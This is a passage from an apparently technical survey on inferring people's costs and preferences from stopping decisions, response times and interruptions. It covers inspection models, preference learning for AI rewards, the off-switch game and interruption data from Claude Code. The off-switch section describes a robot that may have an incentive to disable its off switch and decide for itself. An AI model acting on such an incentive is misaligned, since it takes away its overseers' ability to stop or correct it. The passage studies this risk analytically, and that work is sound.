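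With two possible truths, they prove that some stopping rule produces any distribution of final beliefs whose average equals the prior, although certainty would take forever. They also prove that, for rules that eventually stop, the expected cost of sampling depends only on that distribution, and not on which stopping rule produced it. If each unit of time costs the same, the expected cost is proportional to the average increase, from the prior to the final belief, in

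Λ(q) = (2q − 1) log(q/(1 − q)),

where q is the probability of one of the two truths. This is the expected log-likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly a belief favours one truth over the other.

The converse also holds. Suppose a person acquires information once, at a cost equal to the average of some smooth, convex function of their final belief, minus its value at the prior. Morris and Strack show that a stopping problem with the same costs always exists, provided that the cost per unit of time may depend on the current belief q. Economists often measure the cost of information by the expected reduction in entropy. In the corresponding stopping problem, the cost per unit of time is proportional to q(1 − q), so it falls as the person becomes more certain. Morris and Strack consider this plausible for mental effort but less natural for gathering physical evidence.

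An observer who is willing to assume one of these cost functions can learn much more from the verdicts. Suppose the inspector can be right with probability q at a price of κΛ(q), where κ is an unknown constant. Raising q slightly saves L times the increase in q, so the best accuracy satisfies L = κΛ′(q). The slope Λ′ is 6.52 at an accuracy of 0.8 and 13.28 at 0.9, so the ratio of the two costs of a mistake is point identified without any data on the number of tests. With the entropy price, the slope is log(q/(1 − q)), which gives a different ratio:

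| Assumption about the cost of evidence | L₂/L₁ implied by accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | at least 1 |
| Each unit of time costs the same | 2.04 |
| Price proportional to the reduction in entropy | 1.58 |

The verdicts can't tell the observer which row to use, since all three fit them exactly.

An observer who knows how evidence arrives can use the average time spent on each batch to reject behaviour that NIAS and NIAC accept. If evidence arrives continuously at a constant quality, an optimal inspector needs Λ(0.9)/Λ(0.8) = 2.11 times as long to reach 90 percent accuracy as to reach 80 percent. With separate observations the ratio can be somewhat different, because the last one may carry the belief past the stopping threshold. Suppose the inspector spends 3 units of time on toy bolts and 30 on aircraft bolts. Comparing the two strategies gives L₁ ≤ 270 ≤ L₂, so the data satisfy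 NIAS and NIAC. Under the constant-quality assumption, however, the inspector could have reached 90 percent in 6.3 units, or 99.98 percent in the 30 they used.

The time taken on each decision would be even more informative. For example, in the model from *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015), quick choices are more likely to be correct.

When there are more than two possible truths, Morris and Strack find that stopping rules can no longer produce every distribution of beliefs. Suppose a batch of bolts may be too light, correct or too heavy, with equal prior probabilities, and the evidence drifts downwards, stays level or drifts upwards accordingly. If the two drifts are equally strong, the quantity

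P(light) × P(heavy) / P(correct)²

starts at 1 and falls at a fixed rate, whatever the evidence turns out to be. The inspector can therefore never think that the batch is light with probability 0.45, heavy with probability 0.45 and correct with probability 0.10, because the quantity would then be about 20. A single test that detects any wrong weight, without showing the direction, could produce that belief.

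With three possible truths, a final belief can therefore show that someone did not reach it by watching evidence of this kind. But the observer sees only verdicts, and an inspector may reach the same verdict from several different beliefs. Suppose an inspector rejects some batches because they are almost certainly light, and equally many because they are almost certainly heavy. The rejected batches could then be 45 percent light, 45 percent heavy and 10 percent correct, just as they could be if the inspector had assigned those probabilities to every rejected batch. To tell these two kinds of inspector apart, the observer would need them to record why they rejected each batch.

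## How well do the estimators work on finite data?

In the last section, the observer knew exactly how often the inspector's verdicts were right. A real observer has to estimate this from a limited number of batches. Suppose the records cover 400 batches of toy bolts, with 20 percent of verdicts wrong, and 400 batches of aircraft bolts, with 10 percent wrong. Aircraft bolts took three more tests per batch on average, so preventing one mistake seems to take 3/(0.20 − 0.10) = 30 extra tests. But with 400 batches of each kind, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 0.10 is about 0.05 to 0.15, so the true number could be anywhere from 20 to 59 tests. With 40,000 batches of each kind, the range narrows to between 28.6 and 31.5.

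Observing more batches would not narrow the range of 30 to 80 tests for the cost of a mistake with aircraft bolts, because that range was calculated as if the frequencies were known exactly.

### Recovering the costs of mistakes

In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the published version of their paper, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2023) tested their method on simulated decision makers whose costs they knew. In the first test, the decision maker had to work out which of two equally likely hypotheses was true. Observations averaged +1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other, with a variance of 2. The two kinds of mistake cost 2 and 2.5 in the first environment, 4 and 3 in the second, and 6 and 6 in the third. After 100,000 simulated trials, the observer received the frequency of each verdict under each hypothesis and the average number of observations.

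The second test was a search for an object that was equally likely to be in any of three places. Looking in the right place found the object with probability 0.70, 0.68 or 0.60, depending on the place. Looking in the first place always cost 1, and the costs of looking in the other two varied between 0.5 and 4 across three environments. This test used 1,000,000 trials.

In both tests, the true costs satisfied all the inequalities. The simulated decision makers were optimal, so the true costs would always satisfy the inequalities if the frequencies were exact. The tests therefore show only that sampling error did not exclude the true costs at these sample sizes. It is harder to judge how many other costs also fit, because the paper plots the fitting costs for one environment at a time and holds the costs in the other two at their true values. An observer who didn't know those values would usually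 find that a wider range of costs fit.

A third test produced a single estimate of the costs instead of a range. It used 100 environments and four equally likely hypotheses, which gives 12 kinds of mistake per environment and 1,200 unknown costs, each drawn at random between 4 and 10. The estimator chooses costs to maximize the total margin by which the decision maker's own strategy in each environment outperforms the strategies from the other environments, minus a penalty for large costs. With 10 million trials, the lowest relative error was 0.042, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy describe as up to 95 percent accuracy.

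Guessing 7 for every cost, without using the data, would have given a relative error of about 0.24, because all the costs lay between 4 and 10. The estimator's error was 0.042, about a sixth of that, so it did learn something about which mistakes had higher costs. But 0.042 was the lowest error among many penalty weights between 0 and 100. A heavier penalty shrinks the estimates toward zero, and the error began to rise sharply at a weight of about 75. Finding the best weight required knowing the true costs, so an observer of a real inspector would need another way to choose it.

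### When the observer knows how reliable the tests are

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also compared their estimator with two algorithms that Choi and Kim published in 2011. The older algorithms apply to a much wider class of problems, but they require the reliability of each observation and the decision maker's belief at every step. The new estimator requires only the verdicts, the truth and the average number of observations. The comparison used four environments, two hypotheses and costs drawn at random between 5 and 25.

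The older algorithms' error was about 27 percent lower than the new method's when they had correct information, but the new method's error was about 60 percent lower than theirs when they had the wrong reliability for the observations. The size of this second gap depends on how wrong the information was. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy replaced the reliability of a single observation with that of the final verdict, so the older algorithms treated one observation as though it were as reliable as the whole series.

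The comparison also measured error indirectly, by how much the expected total cost of the decision maker's actual strategy changed when the estimated costs replaced the true ones. This measure can miss errors in the individual costs. Suppose an inspector makes two kinds of mistake equally often, and they cost 10 and 20. An estimate that swaps the two costs gives the right total and would count as perfect, although it reverses which mistake the inspector considers worse.

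Medical records sometimes show which tests a doctor ordered and their results. Jarrett and van der Schaar's *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020) studies such decisions, where a person chooses which evidence to collect as well as when to commit to an answer. The aim is to infer how that person trades off accuracy, speed and the cost of information.

### False alarms and misses

Before estimating costs, the observer checks whether the records satisfy NIAS and NIAC, the inequalities that must hold if the verdicts are optimal. With few records, chance can make an optimal inspector fail this check (a false alarm) or let a non-optimal one pass (a miss).

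Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy give upper bounds on the probability of each error. They first measure how much the recorded frequencies would have to change to reverse the conclusion. If that change is large, only a large sampling error could have produced the wrong conclusion, and such errors are rare. The bounds fall exponentially as the number of records grows.

In the example with two kinds of bolts, when mistakes have a cost and correct verdicts have none, the records would fail the test only if faulty batches passed more often than good ones. The inspector passes 80 percent of good toy batches and 20 percent of faulty ones, so both rates would have to move to about 50 percent to reverse the conclusion. The bound on the probability of a miss is 9 percent with 50 good and 50 faulty batches of each kind of bolt, and 0.1 percent with 100 of each.

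The rarest combination of environment and truth largely determines the bound. Suppose the observer has 10,000 records for three of the four combinations but only 50 for faulty batches of aircraft bolts. The bound then falls about as fast as it would with 200 records for each combination. An observer who wants a more reliable conclusion should therefore collect more records of faulty aircraft bolts.

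These bounds limit the probability that the inspector is optimal given that the records failed, or isn't optimal given that they passed. A false-alarm rate more commonly means how often an optimal inspector's records would fail. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), the earlier version, bounded both quantities and converted between them by assuming a 50% prior probability that the inspector was optimal.

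If the observer also uses the average number of tests, they must know the longest time an inspection can take, because a few very long inspections could distort the average. The bound for search problems is weaker, since it falls only in inverse proportion to the number of searches. It also requires that the places be equally easy to search and equally likely to contain the target. None of these results bounds the error in the estimated costs.

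### Comments on YouTube

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also applied the method to real data from about 140,000 YouTube videos published between 2007 and 2015, although the abstract mentions 190,000. The environments are 18 video categories, such as news, gaming and music. They treat the viewers in each category as one decision maker, who sees evidence such as the title and thumbnail before responding. The hidden truth is whether the video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The verdict is the overall response after two days, which has six possible values: many or few comments, combined with a surplus of likes, a surplus of dislikes or neither.

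A response like "many comments and a surplus of likes" combines many viewers' choices, so any cost that the method assigns to it cannot be attributed to an individual viewer.

The records satisfied NIAS and NIAC with a margin of 0.00185 times the largest cost, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy call high. They conclude that the viewers' behaviour is consistent with optimal stopping. But almost any records would have satisfied both conditions, because the method placed no useful restriction on the costs of the responses.

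To see why, we can draw a hill-shaped curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. For each response in a category, we find the share of videos with that response that had many views, and draw the tangent to the curve at that point. We set the response's cost for a video with few views to the tangent's height at 0, and its cost for a video with many views to the height at 1. The tangents lie above the curve except where they touch it, so each response has the lowest expected cost at its own point, as NIAS requires.

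NIAC also holds if every category uses the same curve. With its own evidence, a category's average cost is the average height of the curve at its own points. With another category's evidence, its average cost is at least the average height at the other category's points, so reassigning the evidence can't lower the total. The inequalities hold with some margin unless the records contain exact coincidences, such as two responses in a category having the same share of popular videos.

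Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy then tested whether the inferred costs could predict responses to new videos. In the nine categories with enough data, they estimated the costs from 80 percent of the videos and predicted responses to the rest. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual frequencies in two ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Both distances were below 0.3 in seven of the nine categories, which they describe as high accuracy. For one of the measures, total variation, a distance of 0.3 means that 30 percent of the predicted responses would have to change to match the actual frequencies.

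The inferred costs probably contributed little to these predictions. The method starts with the response frequencies from the first set of videos and changes them only if a different response would now have a lower cost under the inferred costs. But it chose those costs so that each observed response had the lowest cost. Unless the share of popular videos differs noticeably between the two sets, the prediction repeats the old frequencies. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy do not report how well those frequencies alone would have predicted the responses.

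The same data also fit a model without a stopping decision. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2020) models viewers as deciding how much attention to give and then responding. As with the bolts, the final responses do not show whether anyone gathered evidence step by step.

### Learning where to stop from recorded paths

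An observer who sees the state at every step has much more data, but few of the recorded decisions are stops because each path contains only one. In 100 paths of 50 steps, 98 percent of the decisions are to wait, so a program that always predicts waiting will be right 98 percent of the time and never identify the stopping region. The stops may also cluster in one part of the boundary. If most people stop early, few paths will reach the part of the boundary where later stops would occur.

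Kuchko designed DO-IQS (Dynamics-Aware Offline Inverse Q-Learning for Optimal Stopping) for such records. "Offline" means that the program learns only from existing records and can't try out decisions.

The program first learns a value for stopping and a value for waiting in each state. It builds on the IQ-Learn method, which derives rewards from these values. The stopping payoff is the value of stopping, and the waiting reward is the value of waiting minus the discounted value of the next state. Training raises the implied rewards for the expert's decisions. It also holds down the value of the starting states, because otherwise the program could do well by assigning high values everywhere. The estimated stopping region is the set of states where stopping is worth at least as much as waiting.

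Finding the waiting reward requires a model of the transitions, so the program trains one alongside the values, updating the two in turn. Kuchko's model predicts a single next state instead of a probability for each possible one, a simplification that the paper calls naive. This would distort the rewards for some problems. For example, the job seeker who accepts offers above 0.6 has an expected value of 0.68 after one more search, but that value would be only 0.6 if the next offer were certain to be the average one, 0.5. An observer who used the average offer would conclude that searching is free, when it costs 0.08.

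Third, the program estimates the waiting reward for each past time step and includes the total in the state. It then adjusts its estimates towards the waiting rewards that the learned values imply. In an ordinary stopping problem, the total should make no difference, because the decision maker keeps it whether they stop or wait. Tracking it may help if the payoff for stopping depends on the total, or if the recorded state omits something about the past.

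Kuchko also tries creating artificial stops near the real ones, a technique known as oversampling. In one version, the weight of the artificial stops halves about every 14 rounds of training. Oversampling works if the states in which the expert stops lie close together. If the stopping region has a dent or several separate parts, an artificial stop may land where the expert would have waited. Oversampling also becomes harder when the state includes more variables, which is one reason for tracking accumulated rewards instead.

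Oversampling stops can help find the stopping region, but it destroys information about the size of the rewards. If artificial stops raised the probability of stopping from 2 to 50 percent, an observer using the logit rule would infer an option value of 0.7λ instead of 3.9λ.

### How well does the program find the region?

Kuchko scores the programs on the stopping region rather than the rewards, because only the region is unique. The main score is balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of stops and the percentage of waits that the program identifies correctly, so a program that always waits gets 50 percent.

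The first test used a point moving at random on a plane, with time steps of 0.02. The payoff for stopping was the squared distance from the centre. The waiting reward was 0.1 per step within distance 1 of the centre and −8 per step outside it. Kuchko calculated the best stopping times for 100 simulated paths, used 70 of them for training and 30 to choose between models, and tested the results on 30 new paths. DO-IQS was only marginally better than the simpler versions when the expert's decisions depended only on the stopping payoff, but noticeably better when they also depended on the accumulated waiting rewards. Kuchko left the original IQ-Learn out of the results because it performed poorly.

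The other tests used a Microsoft dataset on machine maintenance and NASA's data on turbofan engine failures. The aim was to intervene before a breakdown, but not too early. The programs roughly matched or beat an earlier method based on survival analysis. But DO-IQS did poorly on the turbofan data, and Kuchko reports only the simpler versions there. Even basic oversampling improved substantially on IQ-Learn.

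The maintenance tests do not show whether the method can recover anyone's goals, because nobody in these tests decided when to stop a machine. Kuchko set the "expert" stopping time at or near each breakdown, so the program learned to anticipate failures. Harold Zurcher's engine replacements, by contrast, reflect a judgement about whether avoiding a breakdown was worth the price of a new engine.

Kuchko sets the discount factor to 0.99 and argues that if the state includes the date, the learned rewards may compensate for a wrong choice by changing over time. This may protect the estimate of the stopping region. But the rewards then contain the error in the discount factor, so predictions made from them in a new setting could be wrong.

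### Confidence intervals

An observer who calculates the waiting gain h from noisy choices can also quantify the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose the observer records 1,000 monthly decisions, 20 percent of them acceptances, by people with the same standing job offer and the same objective. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the estimate of h is −0.062, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.106 to −0.019. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01 would take about 19,000 decisions.

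This calculation is simple because there is only one state. With many states, the observer may use machine learning to estimate the stopping probabilities and the transition law. Such methods smooth the data to reduce random error, but smoothing also biases the estimates, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this bias. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, whose logarithmic reward appeared in the homeowner example, show how to correct for it and construct confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the value of a policy.

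In the standing offer example, suppose a program smooths the acceptance probability to 0.22 when 20 percent of the people in the sample accepted. Putting 0.22 into the formula for h gives −0.097. At that probability, h falls by 1.74 for each unit increase in p, so an error of +0.02 in p should have lowered h by about 0.035. Adding this back gives −0.062, which is correct to three decimal places. The correction removes most of the error because the remaining error depends on the square of the error in p. In the general method, the remaining error also includes products of the errors in the stopping probabilities and the transition law. These products shrink faster than either error alone.

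A confidence interval for h accounts only for sampling error. With uniform noise, the same 20 percent gave a value of +0.075, which is well outside this interval.

The interval for the waiting reward g also depends on the normalization. It is the same as the interval for h if the observer assumes that the job is worth 0, and runs from 0.894 to 0.981 if the observer assumes that the job is worth 10. With more data, both intervals would shrink, but they would never overlap.

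## What do hesitation and interruption reveal about a person's goals?

When someone chooses between two options, how long they deliberate may indicate how strongly they prefer one of them. When someone switches off or interrupts a machine, that may show they didn't want what it was doing. Both inferences are relevant to AI because developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people supervise AI agents partly by interrupting them.

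### Strength of preference from response times

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between A and B. In the drift-diffusion model, they accumulate evidence about which is better and stop when it is strong enough. The evidence starts at 0, and after t seconds it equals vt plus random noise with variance t. The drift v is the strength of the person's preference for A, and is negative if they prefer B. They choose A if the evidence reaches +b first and B if it reaches −b first, so a more cautious person has a larger b. The model implies that

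probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + exp(−2vb)) and mean time = (b/v) tanh(vb),

where tanh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

Choices alone reveal only the product k = vb, which is half the log-odds of choosing A. The mean time equals k tanh k / v², so an observer who also knows that time can calculate

v = √(k tanh k / mean time).

For example, Gita and Hugo both choose A 88 percent of the time, so k = 1 for both. Gita takes 0.76 seconds on average and Hugo takes 3.05. The formula gives v = 1 and b = 1 for Gita, and v = 0.5 and b = 2 for Hugo. Gita's preference is twice as strong, but Hugo makes equally consistent choices because he waits for more evidence.

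The choice probability follows the logit rule with noise scale λ = 1/(2b). Response times therefore let the observer compare two people without assuming that their choices are equally noisy, though the observer must still assume that their evidence is equally noisy. If the noise in Hugo's evidence had twice the standard deviation of Gita's, his preference would be as strong as hers.

### Is it optimal to stop at a fixed boundary?

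Deliberation is an optimal stopping problem if every second of thought reduces the person's utility. In the classical drift-diffusion model, the person knows how far apart the two options are but not which is better, and it is optimal to stop when the evidence for either option reaches a fixed boundary. Quick and slow choices are then equally reliable. For example, if Gita chooses A 88 percent of the time when she decides in half a second, she also chooses it 88 percent of the time when she takes five seconds.

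*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) models a person who doesn't know how much either option is worth. If the evidence is still inconclusive after a long time, the options are probably nearly equal. Choosing the wrong one would then matter little, so it is better to settle for weaker evidence than to keep thinking. The person therefore requires less evidence as time passes, and quick choices are more likely to be correct than slow ones. They find that the model fits the observed relationship between speed and accuracy better than the classical model does. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the result to people who can choose how to divide their attention between the options. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports evidence from chess moves that is consistent with uncertainty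 about the options' values.

However, fixed boundaries can produce the same pattern if the observer pools easy and hard questions. Easy questions get quick and accurate answers, so quick answers are more accurate on average.

### Response times without a model of the noise

The formula for v relies on a complete model of the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows what an observer can learn without one. In its model, a person's preference fluctuates from one choice to the next. They pick whichever option they prefer at that moment, and the stronger the preference, the faster they choose. The observer doesn't need to know how much a stronger preference speeds up the choice.

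Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee on 60 percent of days. On those days they like tea better by 1 unit, and on the other days they like coffee better by 2, so on average they prefer coffee by 0.2. An observer who saw only the choices would wrongly conclude that they prefer tea on average. Response times could alert the observer to the error, because this person chooses coffee faster than tea.

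Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this idea into a test. The observer can conclude that the person prefers tea on average if, for every time limit, the person chooses tea within that limit at least as often as coffee. The choices made within a limit are those where the leading option was ahead by more than some amount. If the person passes the test, tea is ahead by any given amount at least as often as coffee is, so the average can't favour coffee. The person in the example fails because all their quickest choices are for coffee.

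If the fluctuations are symmetric around their average, the observer can also compare the strengths of different preferences. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 80 percent of the time. Tea is then behind 20 percent of the time, so by symmetry it is ahead by more than twice its average lead another 20 percent of the time. These are the quickest quarter of the tea choices, since 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The slowest time in that quarter therefore corresponds to a lead of exactly twice the average.

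The observer can do the same for tea and juice, using the percentile (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of choosing tea. If the time for tea and coffee is longer than the time for tea and juice, tea's average lead over coffee is smaller. The observer can then conclude that the person prefers coffee to juice without seeing a choice between the two. Mean or median times would not be reliable for this.

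The general test always finds the right preference if the data come from a model with symmetric noise, or from a drift-diffusion model with fixed or narrowing boundaries. *Time Will Tell* (2021), the published version, also reports "remarkable prediction accuracy". The observer no longer has to assume a shape for the noise, but must assume that stronger preferences produce quicker choices.

### Learning rewards for AI systems

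Developers often train language models by asking annotators which of two answers they prefer, then fitting a reward function to the choices, usually with the logit rule. These choices contain little information about how strong a strong preference is, because an annotator who almost always makes the same choice might have a fairly strong preference or an overwhelming one.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. A customer who skips a product at once probably dislikes it more than one who hesitates before skipping it. The paper's method counts each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, then divides the average choice by the average response time. In the drift-diffusion model, the result is v/b.

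The table shows how much information about v the times can add when b = 1 and the observer knows b. The last column gives how many choices without times would be as informative about v as one choice with its time.

| Strength of preference v | Chooses A | Mean time in seconds | Choices without times equal to one with its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
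| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

In 100 decisions, a person with v = 2 will choose B about twice and a person with v = 4 will probably never choose it. Their mean decision times differ by almost half, which is much easier to detect.

Li and colleagues tested their method with three datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant's data and used it to simulate the participant's responses to a program that asked questions to find their favourite option. Given the same total response time, the program made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices.

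In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extend the approach to more complicated reward functions, such as neural networks. For linear rewards, they prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error with response times grows only polynomially. With their method, small errors in estimating the average response time have only a second-order effect on the estimated rewards. They tested it on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the response times, using another model's scores as the true rewards. The test therefore shows how much response times help if people follow the drift-diffusion model, but doesn't show whether people follow it.

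*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. Some annotators are faster than others whatever they are judging, so the method compares response times only within groups, such as the answers from one annotator. It ranks the choices in each group from fastest to slowest and looks for a reward function in which faster choices have larger differences in reward between the options. On simulated data, it needed 61 to 83 percent as many examples to perform as well as learning from choices alone. It lost this advantage when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times, which suggests that the improvement came from the times themselves. Their test on language data used agreement between annotators instead of response times.

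### When annotators disagree

Response times can also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 70 percent of people mildly prefer answer A, with v = 0.5, and 30 percent strongly prefer answer B, with v = −2. The average preference is −0.25, in favour of B. But if b = 1 for everyone, 52 percent of choices will be for A, and a reward function fitted to the choices alone will slightly favour A. B's supporters take 0.48 seconds on average and A's supporters take 0.92, which shows that B's supporters feel more strongly.

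Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that an observer can recover the average preference even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time, chosen so that the weighted choices of people with preference v average exactly v. For very quick choices, the weight is roughly b divided by the response time, so these choices count for more. The observer can estimate b from the quickest responses if b is the same for everyone.

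The method was tested on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The aim was to recover the average of the 98 people's preferences from a pool of anonymous choices. On a scale where 1 means that the estimated preferences point in exactly the right direction, the method scored about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, and a method without response times scored between 0.993 and 0.994. The improvement was small because choices alone were nearly enough. The target average also came from each person's choices, so the test does not independently check whether response times measure how strongly people feel.

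In a related result, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) concludes that choices alone are not always enough for a model to learn a new group's rewards from a few examples in a prompt, but choices with response times can be. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models do not currently record response times.

### What else takes time?

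People need time to read before they can decide. If Gita spends 10 seconds reading two long answers and the observer counts this as deliberation, her estimated strength of preference falls from 1 to 0.27. Li and colleagues found in simulations that not knowing how long people spent perceiving the options made little difference, but they assumed that this time was constant for each person. Sawarni and colleagues point out that in language tasks it may depend on the text.

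Reading may also be part of deliberation. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to follow annotators as they read. The annotators reread an answer in about half of trials, most often the one they later chose, and they agreed less when they spent longer reading. An observer who subtracted all reading time might therefore discard evidence that a choice was close. But difficult texts could also cause both long reading times and disagreement.

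Distraction has a similar effect to reading. If a phone call adds 30 seconds to one in ten of Gita's choices, her mean time rises to 3.76 seconds and her estimated preference falls to 0.45. Kaufmann and colleagues limit the effect of such outliers by using only the order of the response times.

Caution is harder to account for when each person answers only a few questions. An observer who assumes that Gita and Hugo have the same boundary will compare them by the ratio v/b and conclude that Hugo's preference is a quarter as strong as Gita's, when it is actually half as strong.

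The drift might not measure preference. Suppose Gita and Hugo are inspectors who are right 88 percent of the time, and v reflects the quality of their tests. If each second costs the same, the formula from the inspector's problem gives the cost of a mistake, measured in seconds, as 11.25/(2v²). This is 5.6 seconds for Gita and 22.5 for Hugo. The slower inspector therefore has more at stake, whereas the slower person in the original example had the weaker preference. The observer would have to know what determines the drift before drawing either conclusion.

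### The off-switch game

When someone switches off a machine, the machine can treat this as evidence about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot designed to do what is best for a person but uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can take the action at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

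A rational person lets the robot act only if U, the value of the action, is positive. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a standard normal distribution, so the action is worth 0 on average. The action's expected value rises to 0.80 if the person lets the robot act and falls to −0.80 if the person switches it off, which avoids that loss. The person will let the robot act half the time, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.40, while acting at once is worth 0. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

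The argument depends on the robot being uncertain about U and on the person making good decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They model human error with the logit rule, so that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. For the standard normal belief, the results are:

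| Noise scale λ | Expected value of the action if the person allows it | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Very large (random decisions) | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives in this example, but it can be worse if the robot already expects the action to be good. Suppose its belief about U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Acting at once is worth 1, and waiting is worth 1.08 if the person is rational. If λ = 1, waiting is worth only 0.87 because the person too often stops good actions by mistake, so the robot would do better to act at once.

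Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, so designers can't solve this problem simply by making the robot less certain. They also assume that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and describes the normal distribution and this model of error as typically unrealistic.

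### What else could the person have done?

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats switching off a robot as one of many kinds of behaviour that reveal a reward function, along with demonstrating a task, comparing two outcomes and pushing the robot away. In each case, the person makes a choice, often implicitly, and the robot can consider which rewards would make that choice a good one.

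What a person's choice reveals depends on what else they could have done and how much effort it would have taken. Suppose that interrupting the robot takes effort worth 1. A rational person will then interrupt only if U is below −1. With a standard normal belief about U, the expected value of an action that the person allows is 0.29, compared with 0.80 if interrupting took no effort. An interruption is stronger evidence than before because it lowers the expected value to −1.53.

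Inattention also weakens the evidence. If interrupting takes no effort but the person notices only half of the robot's proposals, and the robot carries out the ones the person misses, an action that goes ahead has an expected value of 0.27. A robot that assumed full attention would overestimate how much the person approved.

### Not stopping yet

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but someone supervising an AI agent can interrupt it at any time while it works. Letting the agent continue counts as waiting, and interrupting it counts as stopping. As in the three-state chain, the supervisor may wait even though the next step has a negative value, because waiting keeps better options available.

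Suppose an agent starts a task in an unexpected way. The user thinks the result is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1.5, an average of −0.25. Watching for another minute reduces the user's payoff by 0.10 but will show which it is, and the user can still stop the agent then without further loss. Watching is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.10 = 0.40, so the user does not interrupt. The user would stop the agent at once if this were the last chance to do so, but an agent that used the off-switch game to interpret the silence would wrongly conclude that the user expected the task to turn out well.

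A user who watches an agent without interrupting would behave differently if the agent could do irreversible damage within a minute. An observer therefore can't infer approval from silence without knowing what the user expects to learn by watching and how easily they can step in later.

The payoff for interrupting also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off to zero, which is harmless for a single decision. But a user who interrupts an agent may then correct it, give it a different task or finish the work themselves. The value of these options can change as the work progresses. Treating that value as zero could lead to wrong predictions, as it did for the homeowner.

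### How often do people interrupt AI agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how often people interrupt Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In the study, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People who had used Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let the agent act without asking permission rose from about 20 percent to over 40 percent.

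Under the logit rule with a stopping payoff of zero, an interruption rate of 5 percent implies that letting the agent continue is worth 2.9λ more than stopping it, and a rate of 9 percent implies 2.3λ. People also become more willing to let the agent work without permission as they gain experience, so it is hard to explain the fall in this value with experience as lower satisfaction with the agent.

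Anthropic attributes the pattern to a change in how people supervise the agent. New users tend to approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users tend to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This explanation could account for the whole increase. Suppose people at every level of experience interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve each action and 21 percent when they don't. If sessions contain equal numbers of turns, raising the share of sessions without approval from 20 to 40 percent raises the overall interruption rate from 5 to 9 percent, even if nobody's goals or opinion of the agent change. These two rates are invented, but they are consistent with the overall figures.

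Anthropic also says that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which require more human input. Among its own staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the other result, which measures interruptions per turn, but it shows that the trend can depend on which users and which measure the observer chooses.

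People also interrupt for different reasons. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent the user had already received enough help, in another 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 percent they had changed the requirements. An agent that treated every interruption as disapproval would misread many of these cases.

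The agent's behaviour also affects how often people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Each question ends the turn, so the observer never learns whether the user was about to interrupt. If a new version asks more questions, the interruption rate could fall even if users are no happier with its work.

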